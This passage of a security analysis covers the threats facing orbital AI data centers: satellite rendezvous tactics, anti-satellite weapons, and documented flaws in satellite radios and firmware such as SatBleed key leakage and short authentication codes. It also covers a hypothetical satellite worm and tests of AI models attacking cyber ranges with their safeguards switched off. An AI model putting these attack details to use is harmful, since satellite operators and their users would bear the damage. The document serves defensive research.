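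The difficulty of changing orbital planes protects a satellite from spacecraft in other planes, but an attacker can avoid it by launching directly into the target's plane. Russia apparently did this in August 2022, when Kosmos 2558 entered an orbit matching that of the American spy satellite USA 326, according to The Space Review.

An attacker can also save fuel by waiting. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of every inclined orbit around the planet's axis, and it rotates lower orbits faster. A spacecraft at 650 kilometers, in a near-polar orbit that stays in sunlight, could drop by 100 kilometers, wait about 200 days for its plane to drift ten degrees relative to the higher orbit, and climb back. The two altitude changes would take a total velocity change of about 110 meters per second, less than a tenth of what turning the plane directly would require. Waiting changes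 only the direction the plane faces, so changing its tilt relative to the equator still takes fuel.

Once the planes match, moving along the orbit takes very little fuel. A craft that drops by five kilometers gains about 700 kilometers a day on the satellites above it, so it could reach one on the opposite side of the Earth in about a month with a velocity change of roughly five meters a second. If a constellation has many satellites in each plane, an attacker could match the plane once and then visit them one after another. The Russian craft may be doing this already. naTemat's *ICEYE-X36 przedmiotem rosyjsko-polskich gwieznych wojen. To się dzieje tu i teraz* reports that two others were closing in on ICEYE-X37 after the October encounter. ICEYE-X37 launched on the same rocket as ICEYE-X36, so their planes are probably close.

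An attacker's satellite that shares a rocket with its target starts in nearly the same orbit. Satellites released together, as Google's prototype and its fellow payloads were, scatter quickly. A speed difference of one meter per second along the orbit separates two of them by about 260 kilometers in a day. But a payload with a small thruster could reverse that drift by changing its speed by a few meters per second, and nobody would find the similar orbits odd.

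Google's later plans would put satellites closer together than Kosmos 2612 came to its target. The Free Press Journal describes clusters of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, and in Google's design neighboring satellites would fly 100 to 200 meters apart. An attacker who took control of one satellite, perhaps by radio, would already have a spacecraft beside the others. But satellites flying this close together have to measure the distances between them constantly, so a cluster might detect an approaching spacecraft sooner than a tracking station would.

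### Whether the owner would notice

A daily check of the orbit catalog, like SpaceTEE's, would have given early warning of the ICEYE encounter, because anyone following the catalog could see the orbital planes line up in May. But the satellites then stayed nearby for five months, and few operators could keep a satellite switched off for that long. The final approach took only hours, too fast for a daily check to catch.

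Estimates of the smallest distance between the Russian satellite and ICEYE-X36 range from less than ten meters to several hundred. Fakti's *Russian satellite came dangerously close to ICEYE-X36* attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of tracking two craft that move almost identically. Nobody recorded the closest moment, according to naTemat, but Vantor photographed the pair from another satellite when they were about a kilometer apart. An owner relying on the orbital data alone could not have ruled out that the Russian satellite had touched theirs.

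The catalog can also be wrong or incomplete. *Spacecraft information*, a page on the astronomy site In-The-Sky.org, still listed one of the satellites launched with ICEYE-X36 as "TRANSPORTER-10 OBJECT M" in June 2026, more than two years after launch. In November 2022, LeoLabs observed Resurs-P3, a Russian satellite that had been inactive for years, make a large maneuver and approach a Russian military satellite. An operator who had assumed Resurs-P3 could no longer approach other spacecraft would have been wrong. Russian inspector satellites have also released smaller satellites in orbit, so an approaching object may not have been in the catalog the day before.

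Chinese researchers say that Shijian-25 transferred 142 kilograms of fuel to a BeiDou satellite in February 2025, but US tracking data doesn't show the two spacecraft meeting at any time in the first half of that year. McDowell thinks the meeting can't have happened then unless the American system mixed up the objects, according to Geekweek's *Chiny tankują satelity na orbicie?*.

In a crowded orbit, the owner must also handle false alarms. If each satellite had one harmless close pass a year, a fleet of 1,000 would have about three a day, and Starmind's full fleet of one million would have more than 2,700. The owner can dismiss most of these by checking relative speed as well as distance. Two satellites that cross at ten kilometers a second are within five kilometers of each other for about a second, which is far too brief for one to grab the other. To dock, a spacecraft has to match its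 target's orbit and stay close. Harmless satellites that pass slowly are harder to tell from threats, and there will be many, because data centers would probably share their sunlit polar orbits with imaging satellites.

A satellite owner who notices another spacecraft approaching has few legal rights. International law does not explicitly require operators to announce an approach or keep a distance (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). The satellite can move away, but this uses fuel, which shortens its life. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*. An operator with thousands of satellites would have to choose which ones to guard.

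### Destroying or silencing a satellite from a distance

An anti-satellite missile avoids nearly all the difficulties of a rendezvous. It launches from the ground and only has to reach the same point as the satellite at the same moment. The difference in their speeds causes the damage. The United States, Russia, China and India have each tested such weapons against their own satellites. RUSI says that physically destroying another country's satellite would cross a line that nobody has yet crossed.

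One reason for this restraint is debris. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 2,773 pieces from anti-satellite tests still in orbit. Debris lasts longer at higher altitudes. Most fragments at 300 kilometers fall back within months, while many from China's 2007 test, at about 860 kilometers, will stay up for decades. Some of Starmind's satellites would fly even higher, so attacking them could leave lasting debris that endangers everyone's satellites, including the attacker's.

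Debris deters only attackers who need the orbit themselves. According to *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026), the major space powers appear unlikely to attack this way, but a country with less to lose might not hesitate. McDowell told Doyle and Pashankar that data centers doing the targeting for missile defense would be "very much military targets". Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, replied in effect that a large fleet can tolerate losing a few satellites. That argument works well against single missiles but less well against a nuclear weapon that could disable many satellites with one burst, which the US government said in 2024 that Russia was developing. Tight clusters also reduce the advantage of numbers, because fragments from one broken satellite could hit its 80 neighbors.

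On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, whose department includes the Space Force, said that the United States had fielded "on-orbit space control weapons". WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that this was the first such confirmation. Meink didn't say what the weapons were or how they worked. They may not be built to destroy anything, since Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit* notes that militaries now treat satellites as platforms that can jam, dazzle or even capture other satellites. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but allows conventional ones.

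An owner may not be able to tell an attack from an accident. The first Luch satellite broke apart on January 30, 2026, in the disposal orbit where Russia had retired it. Soha's *Vệ tinh do thám Luch bị phá hủy hoàn toàn* reports that analysts suspected a collision with debris.

Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and powerful microwave beams, can blind a sensor or damage electronics without creating debris. Jamming is milder and far more common. The attacker transmits noise on the receiver's frequency, and the link usually recovers when the noise stops. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), 13 countries have or are developing ways to attack satellites, and jamming of GPS and similar navigation signals has become rampant.

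Radio noise doesn't affect laser links, so a jammer could do little to disrupt traffic between Starmind satellites. The jammer could still interfere with the radio links between Starlink and the ground, and with Starmind's backup radio. A satellite that had lost its lasers would need that radio to receive any order, including one to erase its keys and weights.

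## Tests, measurements and intrusions on working satellites

An attacker who gets a satellite to accept his commands can do much more than a jammer, who can only block the owner's. He could turn the satellite's antennas away from the Earth, drain its battery, replace its software or have it transmit its model weights. He doesn't need a spacecraft, because he can try to send the commands from his own transmitter or break into the ground segment and use the owner's.

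### The path of an order

An operator or a scheduling program in the control center writes a command for the satellite. The command travels over a network to a ground station, where a front-end processor prepares it for the antenna. On the satellite, the communication module, a radio with its own small computer, decodes the command and puts it on the internal bus, the shared wiring that connects the satellite's parts. The main computer or another unit then carries it out.

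| Stage | Usual identity check | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Control center | Staff logins | Send orders as the owner |
| Ground station | The station's own network security | Block or record orders, and forge them if the station holds the key |
| Radio link | An authentication code on each order, if the operator uses one | Send orders if there is no code or he has the key |
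| Communication module | It checks the code | Send orders to every unit on the bus |
| Internal bus | Usually none | Imitate any other unit |

An authentication code is a short number computed from the order and a secret key. Encryption is a separate protection that hides the order's contents but doesn't by itself prove who sent it.

Small satellites usually give every command the same authority once they have accepted it, as Planta and colleagues explain in the SatBleed paper. The communication module has to stay on at all times, because without it nobody could command the satellite. Many small satellites also receive signals from all directions, so that operators can still reach one that has lost control of its orientation. This makes it easier for strangers to reach the satellite too.

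Starmind's commands would normally arrive by laser, which is much harder for an outsider on the ground to imitate, but they would still come from a control center on Earth.

### Flaws in three radio modules

Planta and colleagues studied three communication modules that private customers can obtain. The NanoCom AX100, from the Danish company GomSpace, has been on sale since 2014. The UHF II comes from EnduroSat, a Bulgarian company with more than 3,000 modules of various kinds in orbit. SatNOGS-COMMS is an open design from the Libre Space Foundation. The team examined the hardware, analyzed the firmware and fed malformed data to parts of the firmware to see what would fail. They listed 14 weaknesses but were unsure whether an attacker could exploit two of them.

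Some of the authentication codes are too short. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the team estimated that an attacker could try them all in under ten hours over a link carrying 50 million bits a second. At 9,600 bits a second, a common speed for small satellites, trying them all would take about six years of nonstop transmission. The slow radio therefore makes up for the short code, but an orbital data center with fast links would not have that protection.

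In the GomSpace and Libre Space modules, an eavesdropper can also get past the check by reusing something he has overheard. EnduroSat's module accepts new firmware from other units on the bus without checking a signature, which is a risk because the company's satellites can carry payloads from several customers, any of which might be hostile. Only the Libre Space module verifies its software each time it starts.

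The flaw that gave the paper its name is in GomSpace's ground equipment. The company uses the same module in its satellites and its ground stations, and the ground version answers requests that only a satellite should answer. Someone who imitates the satellite can therefore make the ground station reveal the key that authenticates commands. Encrypting the satellite's status reports doesn't prevent this, because the ground unit handles the request before any decryption.

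### Counting vulnerable satellites by their beacons

Operators rarely disclose how they protect their satellites, so the researchers searched SatNOGS, a public archive of signals from more than 400 ground stations. Many satellites regularly broadcast a beacon, a short message about their condition. The researchers found 64 active missions as of August 2025 with a GomSpace signal format that only the AX100 is known to use.

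The researchers downloaded up to 10,000 recordings for each mission and examined the four bytes where an authentication code would be. Two random 32-bit numbers differ in 16 bits on average, so if the four bytes changed much less than that between beacons, they probably contained ordinary data rather than an authentication code.

Twelve missions sent beacons without a code the ground station could check, and another 16 often switched between including one and leaving it out. The researchers inferred that these 28 missions, 44 percent of the 64, were open to a complete and lasting takeover.

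The SatBleed team describes its count of 28 affected satellites as a lower bound because it left out missions with encrypted beacons, and SatNOGS doesn't record every satellite. But the count could also be too high, because the team assumed that operators use GomSpace's own ground station with firmware equivalent to the April 2025 version. An operator with different ground equipment might not have the flaw. The team confirmed SatBleed on equipment in its laboratory but never transmitted to a satellite in orbit, so the evidence that the flaw exists is much stronger than the evidence for the number of satellites affected.

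### Why the flaws may last, and whether they could spread

GomSpace and EnduroSat acknowledged the findings and plan to fix the problems in their next generation of modules. GomSpace also plans fixes for some models now on sale. Satellites already in orbit are harder to fix, because a faulty update to the communication module can permanently cut off contact with the satellite. None of the three modules has a fallback that would reliably survive an attacker's changes.

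The SatBleed leak should be easier to fix, since an engineer can update or replace the unit in the ground station. The operator would then have to change the key on the satellite, in case somebody had already stolen it. The AX100 cannot safely receive a new key by itself, so the operator has to send the encrypted key to the satellite's main computer, which passes it to the AX100.

Planta and colleagues also describe a "space worm", malware that would use one satellite's radio to infect others that carry the same module. They expect that once released, it would be effectively unstoppable, limited only by the satellites' movements and the number of targets. Malware might also hide in a backup computer that operators expect to be switched off.

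Nobody has demonstrated a worm that spreads between satellites. It could spread between unrelated missions only if their satellites' radios could communicate with each other and it could get past any authentication on each satellite. Spreading within a single constellation would be easier, because the satellites already exchange data and may share keys. Laser links wouldn't stop a worm that traveled in the traffic they normally carry.

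### The software behind the radio

Earlier research had concentrated on the satellite's main computer, which carries out the commands that the radio accepts. *Houston, We Have a Problem* (Willbold, 2023) describes a study of this computer's software. After long negotiations, Willbold, a security researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, and his colleagues obtained the firmware of three satellites and found 13 vulnerabilities in it.

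| Satellite | Protection of orders | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTCube-1, an Estonian university CubeSat | None | A copy of its computer | Full control |
| OPS-SAT, a CubeSat of the European Space Agency (ESA) | None on one of its two command radios | A software imitation of its computer | Full control |
| Flying Laptop, a 120-kilogram German satellite | Encryption without authentication | Analysis of the code only | Flaws found but not tested |

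OPS-SAT's developers had software that could encrypt and authenticate commands on its UHF radio, but it was disabled in the version that flew. Flying Laptop had better protection, but its encryption did not prove who had sent a command, so an attacker might have been able to record a genuine command and send it again.

The researchers also found a flaw in a file-storage library that came with GomSpace's onboard computer, which has been used on about 75 missions. On OPS-SAT, only someone connected to a debugging port could have reached the flaw, so counting every satellite with the library as vulnerable would overstate the danger. But another operator might have made the same function available by radio without knowing about the flaw.

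Ordinary computers have defenses that make such mistakes harder to exploit, including memory protection, which stops a program from reading or changing another program's data. Gazagnaire (2026), a software developer writing on his blog, says that most CubeSat missions leave it off because using it would mean redesigning how the software manages memory and communicates with hardware. Without memory protection, a flaw in one function can give an attacker access to everything else on the computer.

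Willbold's team also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who answered questions about 17 satellites. Nine satellites had some measure to keep outsiders from controlling them, three had none, and respondents didn't know or wouldn't say for the other five. Five of the nine relied at least partly on keeping the communication protocol secret. Only two respondents reported penetration testing, in which friendly hackers try to break in.

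The survey doesn't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that most small satellites outside constellations had no protection against unauthorized commands. Only three of the 17 satellites definitely had no protection, and some of the five that relied on secrecy may have had other measures as well. The sample is also small, and all the respondents worked in Europe. The survey does suggest that weak protection was common and that a satellite's size matters. Among the satellites for which respondents named the type of protocol, six of the seven under 50 kilograms used a custom one, and all four over 100 kilograms used a standard one.

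Smaller teams have less money and experience, and many of their members are students. For *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (2025), McAmis, Haas and colleagues interviewed the leaders of eight university satellite clubs to learn what keeps such teams from building secure satellites. A club may use some of the same parts as a company with hundreds of engineers, but we can infer little about the company's security practices from the club's.

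### Two satellites opened to hackers

ESA operated the OPS-SAT satellite from 2019 to 2024 as an orbiting laboratory for outside experiments (Marszk, Fischer et al., *Innovating ground software systems*, 2025). In April 2023, the agency let security researchers attack it. Thales (2023), the French defense company whose team took part, reported that four researchers started with standard access rights and exploited several flaws to introduce malicious code.

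They altered the satellite's images, hid selected areas of the ground and concealed their activity. ESA kept access to the satellite throughout and could restore it to normal operation. The exercise therefore showed that intruders could compromise the integrity of the satellite's data without its owner losing control. On an AI satellite, the equivalent would be an intruder who changes the model's answers while the operator's status reports look normal.

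OPS-SAT is a better comparison for an orbital data center than most small satellites, because it was built to run other people's programs. It was supposed to keep those programs in an isolated area, but another researcher had found a way out, and ESA fixed the flaw. Willbold's team then found that the satellite's main computer treated commands from the payload computer like protected commands from the ground. An intruder who had taken over the payload could therefore have taken over the whole satellite, although nobody tried this in orbit.

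The United States built a CubeSat, Moonlighter, for hackers to attack. It was the target in the final of Hack-A-Sat, a contest sponsored by the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The final took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reports that more than 700 teams entered and five reached the final. The finalists faced seven challenges on the satellite and two on the ground. One task was to make Moonlighter photograph a chosen place and send the picture down, and another was to get around a block on photographing certain places.

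Another challenge required the satellite to fly near the North Pole, although it had no engine. The solution was to feed its GPS receiver false data so it reported the wrong position, according to CyberScoop's *How a hacking crew overtook a satellite from inside a Las Vegas convention center*. The winning team, mHACKeroni from Italy, had 60 members and was the only one to solve a cryptography challenge. The teams could exchange data with the satellite only during a few passes, and even the organizers sometimes failed to connect.

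The contest showed that skilled outsiders can prepare an attack on the ground and carry it out on a satellite in orbit, but not how hard it would be to break into an ordinary satellite. The organizers had deliberately put weaknesses in Moonlighter for the teams to find, and the teams had practised on a ground copy. The organizers also gave the satellite what Hack-A-Sat's *Moonlighter* calls a "cyber payload", which they could recover through a separate communication path that a commercial operator might not have.

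### Listening to satellites with a rooftop dish

Eavesdropping takes much less skill when the satellite's owner or customers don't use encryption. For *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) put a consumer satellite dish on a university roof in San Diego and recorded signals from 411 transponders on 39 geostationary satellites over seven months. A transponder receives a signal and sends it back down on another frequency. The equipment cost about $600, and recording three minutes from every transponder took about a day.

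Half of the links contained unencrypted internet traffic. In nine hours of recorded traffic from T-Mobile, which was using satellites to connect remote cell towers, the team saw the phone numbers of 2,711 users, along with text messages and voice calls. Two minutes of recorded traffic from the Mexican company TelMex contained 142 phone conversations. The team also picked up traffic from American military ships, some of it encrypted, and unencrypted traffic from Mexican military and law enforcement systems.

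Satellite television companies had been encrypting their programs for decades, so the technology was available. *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains why many organizations hadn't used it for their own data. Encryption takes up some of the link's capacity, may need a paid license, uses power at remote sites and makes faults harder to diagnose.

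Aaron Schulman, one of the researchers, gives a simpler explanation in Wired's *Satellites Are Leaking the World's Secrets* (Greenberg and Burgess, 2025), saying, "They just really didn't think anyone would look up." The Soviet navy trusted its cable in the Sea of Okhotsk for a similar reason. American divers had to go there to tap it, whereas a satellite transponder's signal can be received anywhere in its coverage area, which may be as much as 40 percent of the Earth's surface.

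Some organizations didn't know their data was exposed. KPU, an Alaskan telecommunications company, discovered that an encrypted connection had unexpectedly ended at the satellite modem, so the data crossed the satellite link unencrypted. The researchers later rescanned the links of KPU, T-Mobile and Walmart with permission and confirmed that the companies had fixed the problem.

The study concerns confidentiality and doesn't show that anyone could control the satellites. The team only listened, from one location, and received only the half of each connection that went out to remote sites. The satellites only relayed this traffic, which belonged to customers. The study didn't cover satellites in low orbits. The researchers believe Starlink's links are encrypted but haven't checked.

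### Interference with Terra and Landsat-7

Few cases of actual interference with satellites' command links are publicly known, and those are poorly documented. The best known involve two American Earth-observation satellites, Terra and Landsat-7. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described these cases in its 2011 annual report.

According to the commission, Landsat-7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008. Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine in October. In both Terra cases, whoever was responsible completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands. NASA confirmed suspicious events involving Terra but said nobody had manipulated its data or successfully sent it commands.

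Neither the commission nor NASA published technical evidence, so outsiders can't check how close the attackers came to controlling Terra. The attackers may have held back deliberately, or something may have stopped them. The commission noted that the methods resembled ones discussed in Chinese military writings but didn't say China was responsible, and China denied involvement.

The commission also suggested that the attackers might have got in through the internet connection of the satellite station on Svalbard. The station's operator said it had found no sign of this. The reports are therefore good evidence that something happened and that the US government took it seriously, but weak evidence that the attackers got in through a ground station.

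### The attack on Viasat

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the American company Viasat began to cut off satellite internet for tens of thousands of customers in Ukraine and other European countries. Viasat's investigation found that the attackers had entered through a misconfigured remote-access system on the ground and reached the network that operators used to manage KA-SAT, the affected satellite service.

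From there, they sent management commands to customers' modems, erasing data that the modems needed to connect. The malware they used is known as AcidRain. A Viasat executive and an NSA official later revealed that the attackers had also flooded some of the company's servers with traffic, CyberScoop reported. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. The United States, the European Union and Britain blamed Russia.

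The attackers didn't damage the satellite, and Willbold points out that they didn't attack satellite firmware. The modems executed the attackers' commands because those commands came through the normal management network. If the owner's satellites also execute any command from the control center's network, an intruder on that network could do something similar to them.

Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems to get customers back online. Recovery would be much harder for an operator whose satellites had lost essential data, unless the satellites could still receive new software.

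### Whether the ground station is the weakest point

These cases support the common view, shared by Forethought, that an attacker would do better to target the ground segment than the satellite. Ground networks use ordinary computers that attackers know how to break into, and unlike a satellite in low orbit, they are within reach all day. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) lists the front-end processors in ground stations among the devices that intruders might exploit, and SatBleed is a practical example.

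An attacker may not need to break into the owner's ground station. Willbold and his colleagues note that a complete station can cost less than $10,000 and that cloud companies rent out time on theirs. If a satellite accepts orders without authentication, any station with the right radio settings could command it, and guarding the owner's station wouldn't stop such an attack.

What an intruder can do from the owner's station depends on where the keys are kept. If the control center authenticates each order and the satellite checks it, an intruder at the station could block or record orders but could not forge them or alter them undetected. If the station's front-end processor holds the keys, the intruder could command the satellite from there. An owner with stations in many countries can therefore reduce the risk by keeping the keys out of all of them. The control center then becomes the more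 valuable target, but the owner has only that site, and perhaps a backup, to guard.

The record of intrusions may also exaggerate the share of attacks that come through the ground. Investigators can copy and study a ground computer's disks, as they did after the Viasat attack. If someone disabled a small satellite by radio, its owner might blame radiation or a dead battery. But attackers still have good reason to start on the ground, since one management network can give them access to a whole fleet.

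### From CubeSats to the fleets of SpaceX and Google

Most of the detailed tests involved small, cheap satellites, because researchers could get their parts or persuade their developers to cooperate. SpaceX and Google have large security teams and can design their own communication systems, so they are much less likely to leave commands completely unprotected, as the developers of ESTCube-1 did. This is a judgment about the companies, since there appears to be no comparable outside study of the command systems for Starmind or Suncatcher.

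An operator's or developer's size and experience give only limited protection. Flying Laptop's software had errors in how it checked the length of incoming messages, even though Airbus helped develop the satellite. T-Mobile, a large company with a security staff, sent customers' calls through space without encryption. *Orbital Shield* notes that satellites in higher orbits may have stricter reliability standards and more specialized parts than low-cost satellites. AI satellites will fly in low orbits and use many commercial parts, so in this respect they resemble CubeSats more than traditional communications satellites.

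In 2022, Lennert Wouters, a researcher at KU Leuven, used about $25 of homemade hardware to take control of a Starlink user terminal, the dish that a customer puts on the roof. He could run his own software on the terminal and explore the network from there, but he didn't gain control of a satellite. The network seems to have treated the customer's equipment as potentially hostile, which many CubeSats don't do with their own payloads.

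SpaceX's main disadvantage is that so many of its satellites share a design. The 64 missions that use the AX100 have different owners, keys and control centers, so an attacker would have to target them separately, except for any that share keys. Starmind's satellites, by contrast, would all belong to SpaceX and run much the same software. The company can test an update on a few satellites before sending it to the rest, but an intruder who controlled the update system could skip that step.

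On July 24, 2025, Starlink went offline around the world for about two and a half hours because software that ran its core network failed. SpaceX described this as an internal fault, and there is no sign of an attack. The satellites were still working, but customers couldn't use them until engineers on the ground had repaired the software.

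## Evidence on AI systems as attackers

Planta's and Willbold's teams found flaws in satellites by working out what unfamiliar machine code does, a skill few attackers have. AI models can now do much of this work. Tests published in 2026 measure how well the models attack computer networks and ordinary software, though none involved a satellite.

### A hardened network in 15 hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security than an earlier one and that its designers did not deliberately include a route for the attacker to find.

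The models started on a computer with network access but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research department's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its true success rate is still uncertain, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

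The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside.

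AISI also notes that the simulated company runs everything on its own premises, which few companies do today. An air-gapped network has to work that way, so in this respect the range resembles an isolated site more than a typical office. If an attacker's AI could exchange data freely with such a network and nobody was watching, good internal security might delay it by less than a day.

Isolated sites often contain industrial controllers like those at Natanz. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. By May the model had solved the range in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that success rate, an attacker making five independent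 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

Tests on real systems also show large gains. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none at the highest difficulty.

OpenAI rates Astra's cyber abilities as "critical", the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can independently write programs that exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target from a general goal, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers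 at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

### Reading programs without the source code

Programmers write source code, which contains names and comments that people can understand. A compiler turns it into machine code and discards most of those names and comments. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine code. This used to take so much expert time that few people would make the effort for obscure firmware, which gave it some protection.

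By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that had previously taken volunteer teams years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site for such projects, announced its closure on October 15 and said AI had broken the community side of the work.

Games are relatively easy for an AI agent to decompile because, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains, the agent can check its own work. It can compile its reconstructed code, see where the result differs from the original game, and try again thousands of times without human input. The same check would work on a satellite's firmware if the attacker had the firmware file and a suitable compiler.

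Checking whether an attack will work on the satellite is harder. The attacker needs the same radio and computer, or an emulator like the one Willbold's team used for OPS-SAT. An attacker who tests on the real satellite may have to wait for it to pass overhead again between attempts, and a failed attempt might warn the owner. AI also doesn't provide the firmware, which the attacker has to buy or obtain some other way. But once the attacker has a copy, the secret protocols that some operators in Willbold's survey relied on give much less protection.

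Reverse engineering also speeds up attacks on flaws that the developer has already fixed. An attacker can compare a program before and after a security update to see which part changed and work out what was wrong with it. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 updates to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code isn't public. The model built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

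Free models can also exploit software flaws. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. The exploits cost about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

This makes it riskier for satellite operators to delay updates as a precaution against backdoors like the one in XZ, because an attacker may now need only hours to exploit a flaw that an update reveals. Even a two-week trial on a few satellites would leave the rest of the fleet exposed for most of that time. The danger is smaller if outsiders can't reach the faulty program, as with the file-storage flaw on OPS-SAT.

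### When anyone can download the attacker

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that users can easily bypass open-weight models' safeguards because nobody controls access to the models.

Epoch AI estimated on October 16, 2026 that GLM-5.3 was as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for two earlier open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.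 The three groups used different tests, so their agreement on a gap of roughly half a year is fairly good evidence for it.

Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. If he is right, a satellite launched now on a five-year mission would spend at least four of those years exposed to attackers who can run such a model without supervision.

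No one knows how strong the models will be by the end of that mission. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over five years, the slower rate would make the tasks about 180 times as long, and the faster rate about 7,000 times. AISI declines to predict how the rate will change.

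### The cryptography statement of December 5

The results so far concern mistakes in software, which a developer can correct. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Even a program without bugs has these weaknesses if it uses the affected algorithms.

The companies didn't name any algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

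Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into cryptographic weaknesses. The companies appear to be continuing, and they argue that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also described an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected a system in use.

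*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Satellite owners can't check the December findings this way, so they may not know whether the weaknesses affect their own hardware.

### Algorithms that have to last until 2032

The companies didn't mention satellites, but a satellite launched in 2027 on a five-year mission will still be using its original chips in 2032. How much this matters depends on the kind of cryptography. An authentication code on a command usually relies on a secret key shared by the owner and the satellite. Public-key cryptography uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature, and it is secure only while nobody can compute the private key from the public one. The post-quantum standards replace older public-key algorithms,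 so the December weaknesses are probably in public-key algorithms.

The table shows what could happen if a public-key algorithm on a satellite became breakable in practice.

| Use of the algorithm | What an attacker could do | What the owner could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Check at startup, fixed in the chip | Sign software that the satellite will start | Other software, which could add a second check |
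| Check on software updates | Sign a malicious update | The algorithm, if the change arrives in time |
| Attestation | Forge statements about the software | The algorithm, if the signing chip supports another |
| Agreeing on a key for uploads | Read uploads he has recorded | Future uploads only |

The owner has to use the old signature algorithm to sign the software update that installs the new one. If an attacker learns to forge the old signatures before that update is installed, he can install his own key and lock the owner out. A secret that engineers stored on board before launch, like the random seed for SpaceHSM's command link, could give the owner another way in because it needn't depend on public-key mathematics.

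The startup check is harder to repair. Its code and public key are often stored in permanent memory to keep intruders from changing them, so the owner can't change them either. A second check in the update software would block forged updates sent by the normal route, but not an intruder who had found another way to write to the satellite's storage.

Attestation may have the same problem, since the signing algorithm that TEE.fail exploited on Intel's servers uses the older kind of public-key cryptography. Nobody has said publicly that the new weaknesses affect this algorithm. If they did, an attacker could work out a chip's signing key from its public key, without an interposer or three minutes of access to the machine, and keeping the chip in orbit would not protect the key.

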